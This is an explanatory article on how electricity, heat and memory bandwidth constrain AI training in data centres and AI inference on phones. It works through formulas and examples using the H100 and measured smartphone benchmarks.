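# Power and energy limits in forecasts of AI training and deployment

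## The calculation that links power to computation

Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) models, and then run them for users, on specialised chips in large buildings called data centres. Every operation on those chips uses a little electricity, which turns into heat that the building has to remove. A forecast of AI therefore implies a forecast of power use, even if the forecaster does not mention it. Someone who expects a company to train a model of a certain size in 2028 also expects it to have enough electricity to do so, and outsiders can often check the electricity long before they can check the model.

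Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimated that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts of power, roughly what New York State uses at its peak. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power needed to train a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) was doubling every year as of 2025.

### Power and energy

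Power is the rate at which energy is used. It is measured in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A 10-watt LED bulb that runs for an hour uses 10 watt-hours of energy, or 36,000 joules. Press reports often confuse power with energy, and a phrase such as "a gigawatt per year" has no useful meaning for a data centre's consumption.

The average American household uses about 29,000 watt-hours a day (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), equivalent to a steady draw of about 1,200 watts. A megawatt is a million watts. NRECA (2025), the association of American electric cooperatives, equates it to the demand of 750 to 1,000 homes, a small hospital or one large shop. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. The US Department of Energy's *How Much Power is 1 Gigawatt?* (2024) compares it to 100 million LED bulbs or half the output of the Hoover Dam. A typical nuclear reactor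 also produces about one gigawatt (Mueller, 2021, *How Much Power Does A Nuclear Reactor Produce?*).

National statistics usually count electricity in terawatt-hours. A terawatt-hour is what a one-gigawatt plant produces in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and would supply about 94,000 American households for a year. Dividing an annual figure in terawatt-hours by 8.76 gives the average draw in gigawatts, since a year has 8,760 hours. A site's rated capacity, the most it can draw, is normally higher than this average. A data centre with a capacity of 1 gigawatt and an average draw of 0.8 gigawatts uses about 7 terawatt-hours a year, compared with nearly 9 if it ran at full capacity.

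### Counting computation

AI computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, which Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, counts by convention as two FLOP. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Forecasters write large totals in shorthand, with 1e26 for a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

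Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, using a vast body of data. Inference means using the finished model to answer requests. Ostrovsky estimates that a recent frontier training run takes around 1e26 FLOP and a chatbot's reply around 1e14, so one run takes as much computation as about a trillion replies.

Most of this work happens on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation. The example throughout is the H100, an accelerator from the American company Nvidia. Its speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Each operation takes more circuitry and energy in 16-bit format (FP16) than in 8-bit format (FP8). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, explains that halving the precision typically doubles the speed on the same chip. A FLOP figure given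 without a precision is therefore ambiguous by a factor of two or more.

Energy efficiency is the number of operations that a chip performs per joule, written FLOP/J. It equals speed divided by power, because a watt is a joule per second. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, but a footnote says that this is the speed "with sparsity", a method that sets half of the parameters to zero so that the chip can skip them. Dense computation runs at half that speed, about 990 trillion FLOP/s. The chip's thermal design power, the sustained heat output that its cooling has to handle, is 700 watts. Dividing 990 trillion by 700 gives about 1.4e12 FLOP/J. A forecaster who uses the listed speed for dense computation will overstate the chip's efficiency by a factor of two.

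### The formula

One multiplication connects a site's power to the computation that it can do:

C = P × s × e × u × t

- C is the total computation, in FLOP.
- P is facility power in watts: everything that the site draws, including its cooling.
- s is the share of that power that reaches the accelerators.
- e is the accelerators' peak efficiency in FLOP/J, at a stated precision.
- u is utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into useful work.
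- t is time in seconds.

The units confirm that the pieces fit. Watts times seconds give joules, joules times FLOP/J give FLOP, and the two shares have no unit.

Erben and colleagues start from chips, multiplying the number of accelerators by the peak speed of each, the duration and the utilisation. The power formula follows from theirs. A site can run as many accelerators as its chip power (P × s) divided by the rated power of one. Multiplying that number by the peak speed of one chip gives P × s × e. The chip version is more direct when someone knows how many chips a company has. Nobody knows what chips a company will have some years ahead, but there is public evidence of power plants, grid applications and building permits.

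The running example is a campus that draws 1 gigawatt for 100 days. Sites of this size exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest, which Amazon operates for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts for the computing equipment alone, so that its facility power is higher still. The inputs are:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
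|---|---|---|
| P | 1e9 W | the assumed size of the campus |
| s | 0.4 | Epoch AI's breakdown of power in AI data centres |
| e | 1.4e12 FLOP/J | Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, dense FP16 |
| u | 0.4 | the middle of the usual range for large training runs |
| t | 8.64e6 s | 100 days of 86,400 seconds |

The value of s reflects Epoch AI's calculation, based on Nvidia's reference designs, that a site draws about 2.4 times the power of its accelerators once servers, networking, cooling and electrical losses are included. Utilisation stays well below 1 because accelerators spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier step to finish. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical of large training runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60%.

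Of the campus's one gigawatt, 400 megawatts reach the accelerators, enough to run about 570,000 H100s. Together these could perform 5.6e20 FLOP per second at peak, or 2.24e20 at 40% utilisation. At that utilisation, they would perform about 1.9e27 FLOP over 100 days, about 19 times the 1e26 of recent frontier training. In that time the campus would use 2.4 terawatt-hours, as much as 227,000 American households use in a year.

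The calculation uses the H100 because its figures are well documented. The chip is old by now, so 1.9e27 is a low estimate for a campus with current hardware. The following sections keep the same campus and change one input at a time.

A past training run gives some reassurance about the inputs. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, and Erben and colleagues put the computation at 4e25 FLOP. That many H100s draw 11.5 megawatts, which implies a facility power of about 29 megawatts. With the same s, e and u, the formula gives a training time of 72 days. This is plausible because modern runs usually last two to four months, but a utilisation of 0.3 or 0.5 would also give a plausible time.

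The formula only multiplies, so an error in any input changes the result by the same proportion. A utilisation of 0.3 lowers the total for the campus to 1.5e27 FLOP, and 0.5 raises it to 2.4e27. If the developer trains in FP8, e doubles and the total becomes 3.9e27. None of these changes moves the result by a factor of ten, and a check of this kind only has to be accurate to roughly that level. It can identify a forecast that needs thirty times the power anyone is building, but it is too imprecise to resolve a disagreement over 20%.

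Growth rates multiply in the same way. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. If power doubles each year and hardware efficiency improves by about 40% a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for efficiency, together they account for a factor of 2.8. Longer runs, lower precision and better utilisation would have to supply a further factor of 1.4 to 1.8. This split is rough because the trends cover different years and sets of models, but a forecaster who extends the growth in computation should be able to say which inputs will produce it.

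The usual way to check a forecast is to run the formula backwards. Suppose someone predicts a training run of 1e28 FLOP. Dividing by s, e, u and t shows that a 100-day run on H100s in FP16 would need 5.2 gigawatts. The forecaster can then ask whether any company will have that much power by the predicted date, or whether better chips, lower precision or a longer run will reduce the requirement.

### Four things that people call a limit

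Writers on AI and energy use "limit" for constraints that work very differently, and many disagreements about whether power will stop AI come from confusing them.

One limit is a physical ceiling on efficiency, e. Each operation on a conventional chip must dissipate some minimum of heat, however well the chip is designed. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the ceiling at roughly two hundred times the efficiency of chips at the time. Spending more money can't raise this ceiling, but a different kind of device might escape it. The estimate excludes reversible computing, which would recover much of the energy that present chips waste. The ceiling also applies only to computation per joule, so a buyer who reaches it can still get more computation by buying more energy.

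A single device can run only as fast as its surroundings can take away the heat. NVIDIA sells an air-cooled version of the H100 for ordinary servers, rated at 300 to 350 watts, with about three-quarters of the peak speed of the 700-watt version. This kind of limit may be decisive for a phone or a robot, which has no room for a larger cooling system, but a data centre operator can install better cooling or spread the work over more chips. By its rated figures, the slower card does more operations per joule, so a tighter heat limit on each chip need not lower the site's total computation.

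A limit on supply by a date concerns how much power a developer can get and how soon. Ostrovsky describes AI companies that could not get grid connections quickly enough and turned to gas turbines on their own sites. In the formula, this limit caps P for a given year, and the cap changes as construction proceeds. Epoch AI (2025) found that building a gigawatt-scale data centre can take two years or less, so a shortage that limits developers in 2027 may be weak evidence of one in 2030. Developers can also spend more to shorten the wait, within limits, by buying faster equipment or choosing another location. A claim that there is not enough power for a particular run should therefore specify a year.

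Price can also be a limit, since electricity might be available but cost more than the computation is worth. The most that buyers will pay depends on how much money AI earns. Ostrovsky notes that energy costs are small compared with hardware costs, which suggests that electricity would have to become much more expensive before its price alone deterred someone who had already decided to buy the chips.

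Buyers cannot raise the physical ceiling by spending more, but they can raise the other three by paying for cooling, faster delivery or the electricity itself. Whether they will do so depends on their budgets and deadlines. A utility's long queue for connections is a source of delay and does not show that AI is about to "hit the limits of physics".

### Computation and capability

These limits all constrain computation, but they don't directly limit what an AI system can do. More training computation has generally produced more capable models. But developers keep finding better data and methods, and Erben and colleagues stress that the computation needed for a given level of capability steadily falls. A campus limited to 1 gigawatt and the same chips could still produce better models each year.

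An extreme case in their study is Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama 3.1 405B and tuned late in training on pairs of better and worse answers. This tuning step took about 5e20 FLOP, some five orders of magnitude less than the original training. The example campus would need two days for the original training and about two seconds for the extra step, which is too short for any check on power to detect. The step raised the model's average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues call this gain marginal, but they warn that steps that use so little compute can strengthen particular capabilities a good deal.

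Better methods will not necessarily reduce the demand for power, because developers have so far mostly used the savings to build larger models. Ostrovsky observes that the energy needed to train and run a model of fixed capability is falling rapidly, while the total energy that AI consumes keeps rising.

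## Working out what heat and energy allow on one chip

The campus calculation took 1.4e12 FLOP/J from the H100's datasheet, a figure that holds at the voltage and clock speed Nvidia chose. At other settings the chip would do more or fewer operations per joule, and a short formula gives a fair estimate of how many.

### Dynamic power and leakage

A chip consists of transistors, tiny switches controlled by a voltage. A transistor's control terminal, called its gate, and the wire leading to it both hold electric charge, so together they act as a small capacitor. The chip writes a 1 by charging this capacitor to the supply voltage, V, and a 0 by draining it.

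A capacitor with capacitance C takes up a charge of C × V. The supply delivers that charge at voltage V, which costs C × V² of energy. Half of the energy turns into heat while the capacitor charges, and the other half when it drains. If every capacitor charged and drained once per clock cycle, the chip's power would be C × V² times the clock frequency, f. Most of them stay as they are in any one cycle, so the formula needs an activity factor, α, for the average share that switches:

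P = α × C × V² × f

This is the chip's dynamic power. Ho and colleagues put the activity factor of practical devices at around 10%.

A chip also loses power through leakage, because transistors that are switched off still let through a little current, I. This loss, V × I, occurs whether or not the chip is computing. Estimates of it vary widely. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 would lose 520 watts while idle if each of its 80 billion transistors leaked as much as some published measurements suggest. They also cite a 2014 finding that leakage took less than 2% of a processor's energy. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, set aside 20% of chip power for leakage and found that using 10% or 30% instead made little difference to the best design.

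Voltage and frequency usually move together, because transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage. If both are cut by 20%, the chip keeps 80% of its speed, while dynamic power falls to 0.8² × 0.8, or 51%, of what it was. Energy per operation falls to 0.51 / 0.8, or 64%. Leakage makes these reductions smaller. If leakage accounted for 20% of the original power and the leakage current stays the same, total power falls to 57% and energy per operation to 71%.

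On the example campus, the 400 megawatts that reach the accelerators could then run about 1.1 million H100s instead of 570,000. The total over 100 days would rise from 1.9e27 FLOP to 3.0e27, or to 2.7e27 with the allowance for leakage. But the developer would have to buy nearly twice as many chips, and chips cost far more than the electricity they use, so operators generally run them near full power.

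### Dennard scaling and its end

For about thirty years, chipmakers could shrink transistors to improve efficiency without giving up speed. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues set out the rules for this in 1974 in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. If the voltage falls in proportion to the transistor's dimensions, a chip of the same size can hold more transistors and run them faster without drawing more power.

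Taylor (2012), in *Is Dark Silicon Useful?*, works through one generation of manufacturing, in which every length shrinks by a factor of 1.4:

| For a chip of the same area | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Number of transistors | × 2 | × 2 |
| Switching speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Capacitance of each transistor | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | ÷ 2 | × 1 |
| Power at full speed | × 1 | × 2 |

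The last row is the product of the four above it. Smaller transistors use less energy per switch in both columns, because each has less capacitance to charge. That energy falls by a factor of 2.8 per generation when the voltage also shrinks, but by only 1.4 when it doesn't.

The industry never followed the rules exactly. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that chipmakers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, then lowered it roughly in line with feature size to about 1.3 volts at the 130-nanometre generation. Power per unit of area still rose thirtyfold, largely because designers doubled the clock frequency each generation, faster than the transistors were improving.

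Voltage could not keep falling because transistors leak current. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, and its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, a designer has to lower the threshold as well. But some current still flows below the threshold, because thermal motion carries electrons across the barrier. According to Taylor, this current falls at best tenfold for every 60 millivolts below the threshold in a conventional transistor. At that rate, lowering the threshold by 120 millivolts multiplies the leakage by 100. Smaller transistors have the same problem, because the 60-millivolt figure depends on temperature, not size.

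In principle, a logic circuit could work at 50 to 100 millivolts. According to the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, an appendix from the 1990s, going straight to that level from the 3 volts then in use would cut switching energy by a factor of a thousand, but the leakage would be unacceptable. It concludes that a supply of about 1 volt suits a wide range of designs. Horowitz and colleagues treat leakage as something designers should set deliberately. Total energy is lowest when leakage is about 30% of active power, and stays within 10% of that minimum when leakage is anywhere from 20% to 100%.

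Another obstacle, according to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), is that the insulating layer under the gate leaks badly once it is less than seven atoms thick. Manufacturers had to change the layer's material in 2007. The post dates the end of Dennard scaling to the same year, when clock frequencies stopped rising. In the talk *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025), Jouppi, an engineer on Google's accelerators, dates the end to around 2004 and expects the power density of chips to keep rising for as long as transistors keep shrinking.

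### Dark silicon

If each generation doubles the power a fully active chip draws, and the cooling stays the same, only half of the chip can run at full speed after one generation and a quarter after two. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013), Esmaeilzadeh, a computer architect, defines dark silicon as the fraction of a chip that must stay off at all times because of power constraints.

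Taylor's example starts from a processor with four cores (independent processing units) running at 1.8 gigahertz. Two generations later, sixteen cores fit in the same area and each could run at 3.6 gigahertz, for eight times the original capacity. On the original power budget, the designer can run four cores at 3.6 gigahertz and leave twelve dark, run eight at 1.8 gigahertz, or run all sixteen at 0.9 gigahertz. Each option only doubles the original capacity. *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011) argues for running more cores slowly rather than switching some off. A slower core wastes fewer cycles waiting for memory, so its useful work falls by less than its clock speed.

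Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues estimated how much more performance chips could gain from adding cores. They combined three models. The first took the properties of future transistors from either the industry's official roadmap or a more conservative forecast. The second used data on real processors to find the least power and area a core needs for a given speed. The third estimated how fast a chip full of such cores would run twelve parallel programs. For each generation from 45 to 8 nanometres, they added cores until the chip ran out of area, the cores reached their 125-watt power budget, or doubling the number of cores improved performance by less than 10%. They counted the unused area as dark.

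Under the official roadmap, 21% of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres. The average speedup by 2024 would be 7.9 times, compared with 32 times from five doublings. Under the conservative forecast, it would be 3.7 times. Even the lower figure rested on favourable assumptions, such as memory accesses that never delay each other. The official roadmap was more optimistic still. It implied that an Intel laptop core of the time would reach 11.8 gigahertz, which Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues said they did not believe.

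Power was only part of the cause. Even with a power budget of 500 watts, eight of the twelve programs ran no more than ten times faster, because too much of their work had to happen in sequence. By contrast, the best 8-nanometre chip for a ray-tracing program, which computes images from many independent rays of light, had 4,864 cores and only 8% dark silicon. The matrix multiplications that make up most AI work also split into many independent pieces, so the headline projections were a poor guide to AI from the start.

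AI chips then improved far more than had been projected for general-purpose processors. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, shows peak inference speed per Nvidia chip rising a thousandfold in ten years. Dally attributes a factor of 16 to shorter number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2 to sparsity, and only 2.5 to better manufacturing over four generations, from 28 to 5 nanometres.

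Complex instructions matter because a general-purpose processor spends little of its energy on arithmetic. Dally puts one instruction on such a processor at about 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), of which a 16-bit addition uses 0.03 picojoules. The rest goes on fetching the instruction, decoding it and finding its inputs. On an Nvidia chip, a single 16-bit multiply-and-add carries an overhead of 2,000%. An instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers spreads the same overhead over many operations, which reduces it to 22%. Google's accelerators, called TPUs, go further by passing numbers through a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. Jouppi says they use each value fetched from memory more than a hundred times.

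Dally's breakdown supports Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues' view that gains from manufacturing are weak. Applying their result to AI was a mistake because they assumed general-purpose cores, ordinary programs and a fixed power budget of 125 watts. They did call for radically different designs, and such designs worked well for AI because it relies on a few simple operations. Part of the thousandfold gain comes from switching from 32-bit numbers to sparse 8-bit numbers, so a program that still needs 32 bits would gain much less.

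### Getting the heat out

Manufacturers set a chip's thermal design power (TDP) so that its transistors stay below their temperature limit. If the cooling is inadequate, the chip slows itself down.

Heat flux is the power per unit of chip area. The National Academies' appendix gives the limit on a chip's power as P < Q × A, where A is the chip's area and Q is the heat flux its package can remove. In the appendix's example, a chip measuring 4.54 by 4.54 centimetres with a cooling capacity of 50 watts per square centimetre can use about 1,030 watts. The H100 is smaller, at about 8 square centimetres. If all of its 700 watts came from the main die, the flux would be around 86 watts per square centimetre. The true figure is somewhat lower because the memory beside the die uses part of the power.

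Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is rated at about 1,000 to 1,400 watts, depending on the version. Each package holds two large dies, so the total heat has risen much more than the heat per unit area. The difficulty shifts from getting heat through the chip's surface to carrying it out of a crowded server.

A litre of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air for the same rise in temperature. Removing 700 watts with a rise of 15 °C takes about 39 litres of air per second, or 11 millilitres of water. A server with eight H100s uses 11.3 kilowatts, according to Dally. Cooling it with air at the same temperature rise would take about 630 litres per second, and a rack holds several servers. In a liquid-cooled server, water or another coolant runs through a metal plate that sits on the chip, so designers can pack hot chips closely together.

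Google first used water cooling in its third TPU generation. According to Jouppi, the second used air because it drew less power and air cooling was quicker to bring to market. The third had twice as many matrix units per core, and a full system had four times as many chips as its predecessor and ten times the performance. Water cooling let Google run more powerful chips closer together, but it did not reduce the energy each operation needs.

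### Arithmetic is cheap and moving data is expensive

The energy of computation depends heavily on how far the data moves. A wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, according to Ho and colleagues, and this hardly changes as chips shrink. Changing the voltage on a wire of capacitance C by V takes ½ × C × V² of energy, which is 0.64 picojoules for one centimetre at 0.8 volts. Moving a single bit that far therefore takes four times the energy of a 16-bit operation.

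The table gives rough values in picojoules (pJ). DRAM is the large main memory outside the processor die, and SRAM is the small, fast memory on the die.

| Operation | Energy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One FP16 operation | 0.15 pJ | Ho and colleagues, modern chips |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 0.6 pJ | same |
| Moving one bit off a chip | 1–10 pJ | same |
| Fetching one bit from DRAM | 5 pJ | same |
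| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 pJ | Dally, 45-nanometre chips |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 pJ | same |
| FP16 multiplication | 1.1 pJ | same |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 pJ | same |
| Reading 32 bits from a small SRAM | 5 pJ | same |
| Reading 32 bits from DRAM | 640 pJ | same |

Reading a 16-bit number from DRAM takes 80 picojoules, at 5 picojoules per bit, which is as much energy as about 530 operations. A chip that fetched its numbers from DRAM for every multiplication would use almost all its energy on memory access. Chips therefore have to reuse each number many times, which matrix multiplication makes possible. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² inputs, or about n operations per input.

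Dally lists the H100's memory speed as 3.4 terabytes per second, or 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers a second. At its peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s, the chip does about 580 operations for each number it can fetch. At the energies in the table, memory at full speed would draw about 136 watts and the arithmetic about 149. The remaining 400 watts or so would go to moving data around the chip, instructions and control, and leakage. These figures are rough, but they suggest that arithmetic circuits that used no energy would save only about a fifth of the chip's power.

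Some work reuses fetched data much less. When a model writes a reply for a single user, it uses most parameters for only one multiplication and one addition per word or word fragment. Fetching the parameter takes 80 picojoules, while the arithmetic takes 0.3. The datasheet's FLOP/J is therefore a poor guide to the energy such a task uses. Operators avoid the problem by answering many users at once, so each fetched parameter is used for all of them.

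The gap has widened because the parts of a chip improve at different rates, which is one of the lessons in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021). A reader's notes on that paper, *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (kevins981, 2021), list how much energy efficiency improved between 45 and 7 nanometres. Multipliers improved by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2, SRAM by 1.3 to 2.4, and wires by less than 2. DRAM improved by a factor of 6.3 because of high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips beside the processor.

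Memory also limits how much energy specialised circuits can save. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) finds that most programs on general-purpose processors use more energy in memory than in the processor itself. If memory uses half of the total, even a processor that used no energy would only halve the total. Very large savings require the memory to be idle most of the time, and few programs reuse their data enough to allow that.

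### What the low-power methods save and cost

Chip designers have several ways to reduce energy per operation. A datasheet's FLOP/J figure already reflects much of what they have done, so a forecaster should not multiply it by the savings below.

Lowering voltage and frequency together saves energy but reduces speed, as in the 20% example. Lowering frequency alone reduces power but doesn't save energy, because each operation still charges the same capacitors to the same voltage and leakage current flows for longer. If leakage is 20% of power, slowing the clock by 20% raises the energy per operation by 5%. The energy needed for a gain in speed also depends on the voltage. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that, in a simple circuit, a small gain in speed takes about sixty times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. Chips that run near their top speed can therefore save a lot of energy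 by slowing down a little, and running work in parallel on additional units can recover the lost speed.

Clock gating stops the clock signal to idle parts of the chip, which lowers α in the formula. It barely reduces performance, but it saves only the energy that the idle parts were wasting on switching, and leakage continues. A busy accelerator has less idle circuitry to stop than a phone that is not in use.

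Power gating also stops the leakage by disconnecting the idle part from its supply. The extra switch slows the circuit slightly, and the part needs time to wake up and may have to reload its data, but power gating is worthwhile when idle periods are long. Horowitz and colleagues consider a device that is active 1% of the time. Without power gating, its designers would have to raise the threshold voltage to limit leakage, then raise the supply voltage to recover the speed, which would roughly double the energy of every operation.

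Near-threshold operation lowers the supply voltage to just above the threshold voltage. Taylor warns that speed falls by more than energy does, so the chip needs many slow cores to compensate. A small Nvidia test chip that Dally describes runs at 1,760 megahertz at 1.05 volts, the top of its voltage range, and at 152 megahertz at 0.46 volts, the bottom. By the formula, dynamic energy per operation falls to about a fifth, while speed falls to less than a tenth. Matching the original speed would take nearly twelve times as much silicon. Small manufacturing differences between transistors also matter more at low voltage, because the shifts they cause in the threshold are larger relative to the gap between the supply and the threshold. The method suits a sensor with a small battery and little to do, but it is hard to justify for a data centre that pays tens of thousands of dollars per chip.

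Using fewer bits reduces the energy of both arithmetic and data movement. In Dally's figures, an 8-bit multiplication takes about a fifteenth of the energy of a 32-bit one, close to the sixteenth expected if energy grows with the square of the number of bits. The energy needed to move a number falls only in proportion to its length, so a whole chip gains less than its multipliers do. Shorter formats also have larger rounding errors and cover a smaller range of values. Google had trouble with the range of standard FP16, so it trained with a different 16-bit format that keeps the range of 32-bit numbers but is less precise. For inference, Nvidia's test chip uses 4-bit numbers with a separate scaling factor for each small group, and Dally reports a negligible loss of accuracy on the language model BERT. That result may not hold for much larger models or for training.

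Keeping data close to the arithmetic reduces the largest energy uses in the table. Dally puts the energy of reading one 32-bit word at 5 picojoules from a local memory of a few kilobytes, 50 from a memory of some megabytes elsewhere on the chip, and 640 from DRAM. But on-chip memory takes up area that could hold more multipliers, and programmers or their software tools have to arrange the work so that data stays where it is needed. Dally also estimates that the parameters of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, fill the DRAM of 20 accelerators, so a model of that size cannot fit in the megabytes of memory on one chip.

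## Estimating what phones, laptops and robots can run

A phone's memory bandwidth, the rate at which its chip can read memory, is far lower than an H100's and limits the speed of a single reply. The phone sheds its heat through its case, which limits the speed it can keep up for more than a minute or so. Its battery limits how much text it can generate between charges.

### The bound from memory bandwidth

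A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. For each token it has to read all its active parameters, meaning those that it uses for that token, from DRAM. This gives an upper bound on speed:

r ≤ B / (N × b / 8)

- r is the speed in tokens per second.
- B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second.
- N is the number of active parameters.
- b is the number of bits per parameter, which division by 8 turns into bytes.

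A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each must read 4 gigabytes (GB) from memory for every token. With a memory bandwidth of 50 GB per second, it can generate at most 12.5 tokens a second. Ho and colleagues give 5 picojoules per bit for DRAM, so memory alone uses 0.16 joules per token, or 2 watts at 12.5 tokens a second. Long conversations lower the maximum speed because the model must also read its key-value cache, the data it stores about the text so far. *RooflineBench* (2026) includes this cache along with the parameters when it counts memory traffic.

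For a flagship phone, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) assumes about 77 GB per second of bandwidth, which allows at most 19 tokens a second for the same model. In *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured only 57 to 60 GB per second from the main processor (CPU) and graphics processor (GPU) of a Xiaomi 15, which lowers the bound to 14 or 15 tokens a second. The phone's neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit built for AI, reached 39.7 GB per second when it read the memory directly.

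Arithmetic speed is far from being the limiting factor. The same phone's GPU reached 4.2 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, enough arithmetic for about 260 tokens a second from an 8-billion-parameter model. A phone's advertised operations per second are therefore a poor guide to how fast it generates text.

The next table compares the bound at 58 GB per second with the speeds Cai and colleagues measured on the Xiaomi 15's CPU, using the open-source program llama.cpp and 4-bit parameters.

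| Model | Read per token | Bound (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) | Share of bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.5 GB | 116 | 70 | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.75 GB | 77 | 54 | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5 GB | 39 | 27 | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.5 GB | 17 | 13 | 80% |

The bound is fairly accurate for the largest model. Part of the remaining gap comes from the inputs, since the parameter counts in model names are rounded and 4-bit formats store scaling factors as well as weights. Small models fall further short of the bound, probably because fixed work for each token takes up a larger share of their time.

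The bound applies only to writing, because a model processes the tokens of a prompt together and so uses each parameter it fetches for many tokens. On a OnePlus 15, the 7-billion-parameter model read 1,411 tokens a second at 0.007 joules per token but wrote only 16.8 a second at 0.4 joules per token. Summarising a long document therefore suits a phone much better than reasoning at length before a short answer.

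### Energy per token and the battery

Cai and colleagues measured 0.31 to 0.88 joules per token for the 7-billion-parameter model on the CPUs and GPUs of two phones from 2025, depending on the phone and the software. Memory reads alone would take 0.14 joules per token at 5 picojoules per bit. The measurements cover the main chip, and the DRAM is a separate part, so the total energy is probably higher.

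Time explains part of the difference. In *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026), the energy of a token depends on both the bytes read and the time taken, because circuits draw power while they wait, so inefficient software that adds delays also uses more energy. Cai and colleagues estimate that better settings for the CPU's frequency and the NPU's sleep and polling could save up to 53% of the energy when the NPU does the work. *BitLLM* (2026), a system for phone GPUs, reports reductions in energy per token of up to 89%. Both figures are best cases, but they show that energy per token can fall substantially on existing phones.

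If a phone uses 0.45 joules per token and has a 15 watt-hour (54,000-joule) battery, a full charge is enough for 120,000 tokens when the phone does nothing else. A user who reserves a tenth of the battery for AI gets 12,000 tokens, or 24 replies of 500 tokens. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would use about 8% of the battery on one question.

Smaller models can generate more text per battery charge. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 16 Pro to generate twenty essays of 819 tokens each. The battery fell by 5%, which implies about 400 such essays per charge.

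### Burst speed and sustained speed

The iPhone generated those essays with a one-second pause between them. It peaked at 40.5 tokens a second, but after two essays, in less than a minute, heat had begun to slow it. By the last four essays it was generating 23.7 tokens a second, 41.5% below the peak. If the battery holds 15 watt-hours, the 5% drain over eleven minutes corresponds to an average of about 4 watts. This estimate is rough because a 5% change in battery level is a coarse reading.

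A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed less, from 12.2 to 10.4 tokens a second, and settled at about 1.5 watts. But Tummalapalli and colleagues had eased the load on the phone by keeping the screen off and feeding it the prompt in small pieces, so that reading 258 tokens took a minute and a half. In earlier runs without these settings, the operating system forced the GPU down to its lowest frequency. They tested only one unit of each phone, and the phones ran different software, so the results don't show that one brand handles heat better than another.

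The speeds in the table above are burst speeds. Cai and colleagues cooled each phone before a test and saw no slowdown from heat. On a Xiaomi 17, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 12.6 tokens a second at 0.50 joules each, which is 6.3 watts. Neither phone in the essay test sustained that much. With 3 watts as a working value for sustained heat, the three limits for such a model are:

| Limit | Inputs | Result |
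|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 58 GB/s, 3.5 GB per token | at most 17 tokens/s in a burst |
| Sustained heat | 3 W, 0.45 J per token | about 7 tokens/s for as long as the battery lasts |
| Battery | 15 Wh, 0.45 J per token | about 120,000 tokens per charge |

The last row works out to about 2 tokens a second over a 16-hour day, with no charge left for the screen or the radio. An assistant that answers a few questions an hour can run at burst speed, but the battery limits one that listens and generates tokens all day to an eighth of that speed.

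Whether slowing down saves energy is less clear. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) warns that it can raise total energy use because the job takes longer. But on the Galaxy, power fell faster than speed, so the last essay took 0.128 joules per token, compared with an average of 0.146. This fits the savings from lower voltage and frequency described earlier. If the screen had been on, powering it for longer might well have cancelled out the saving.

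### Laptops and robots

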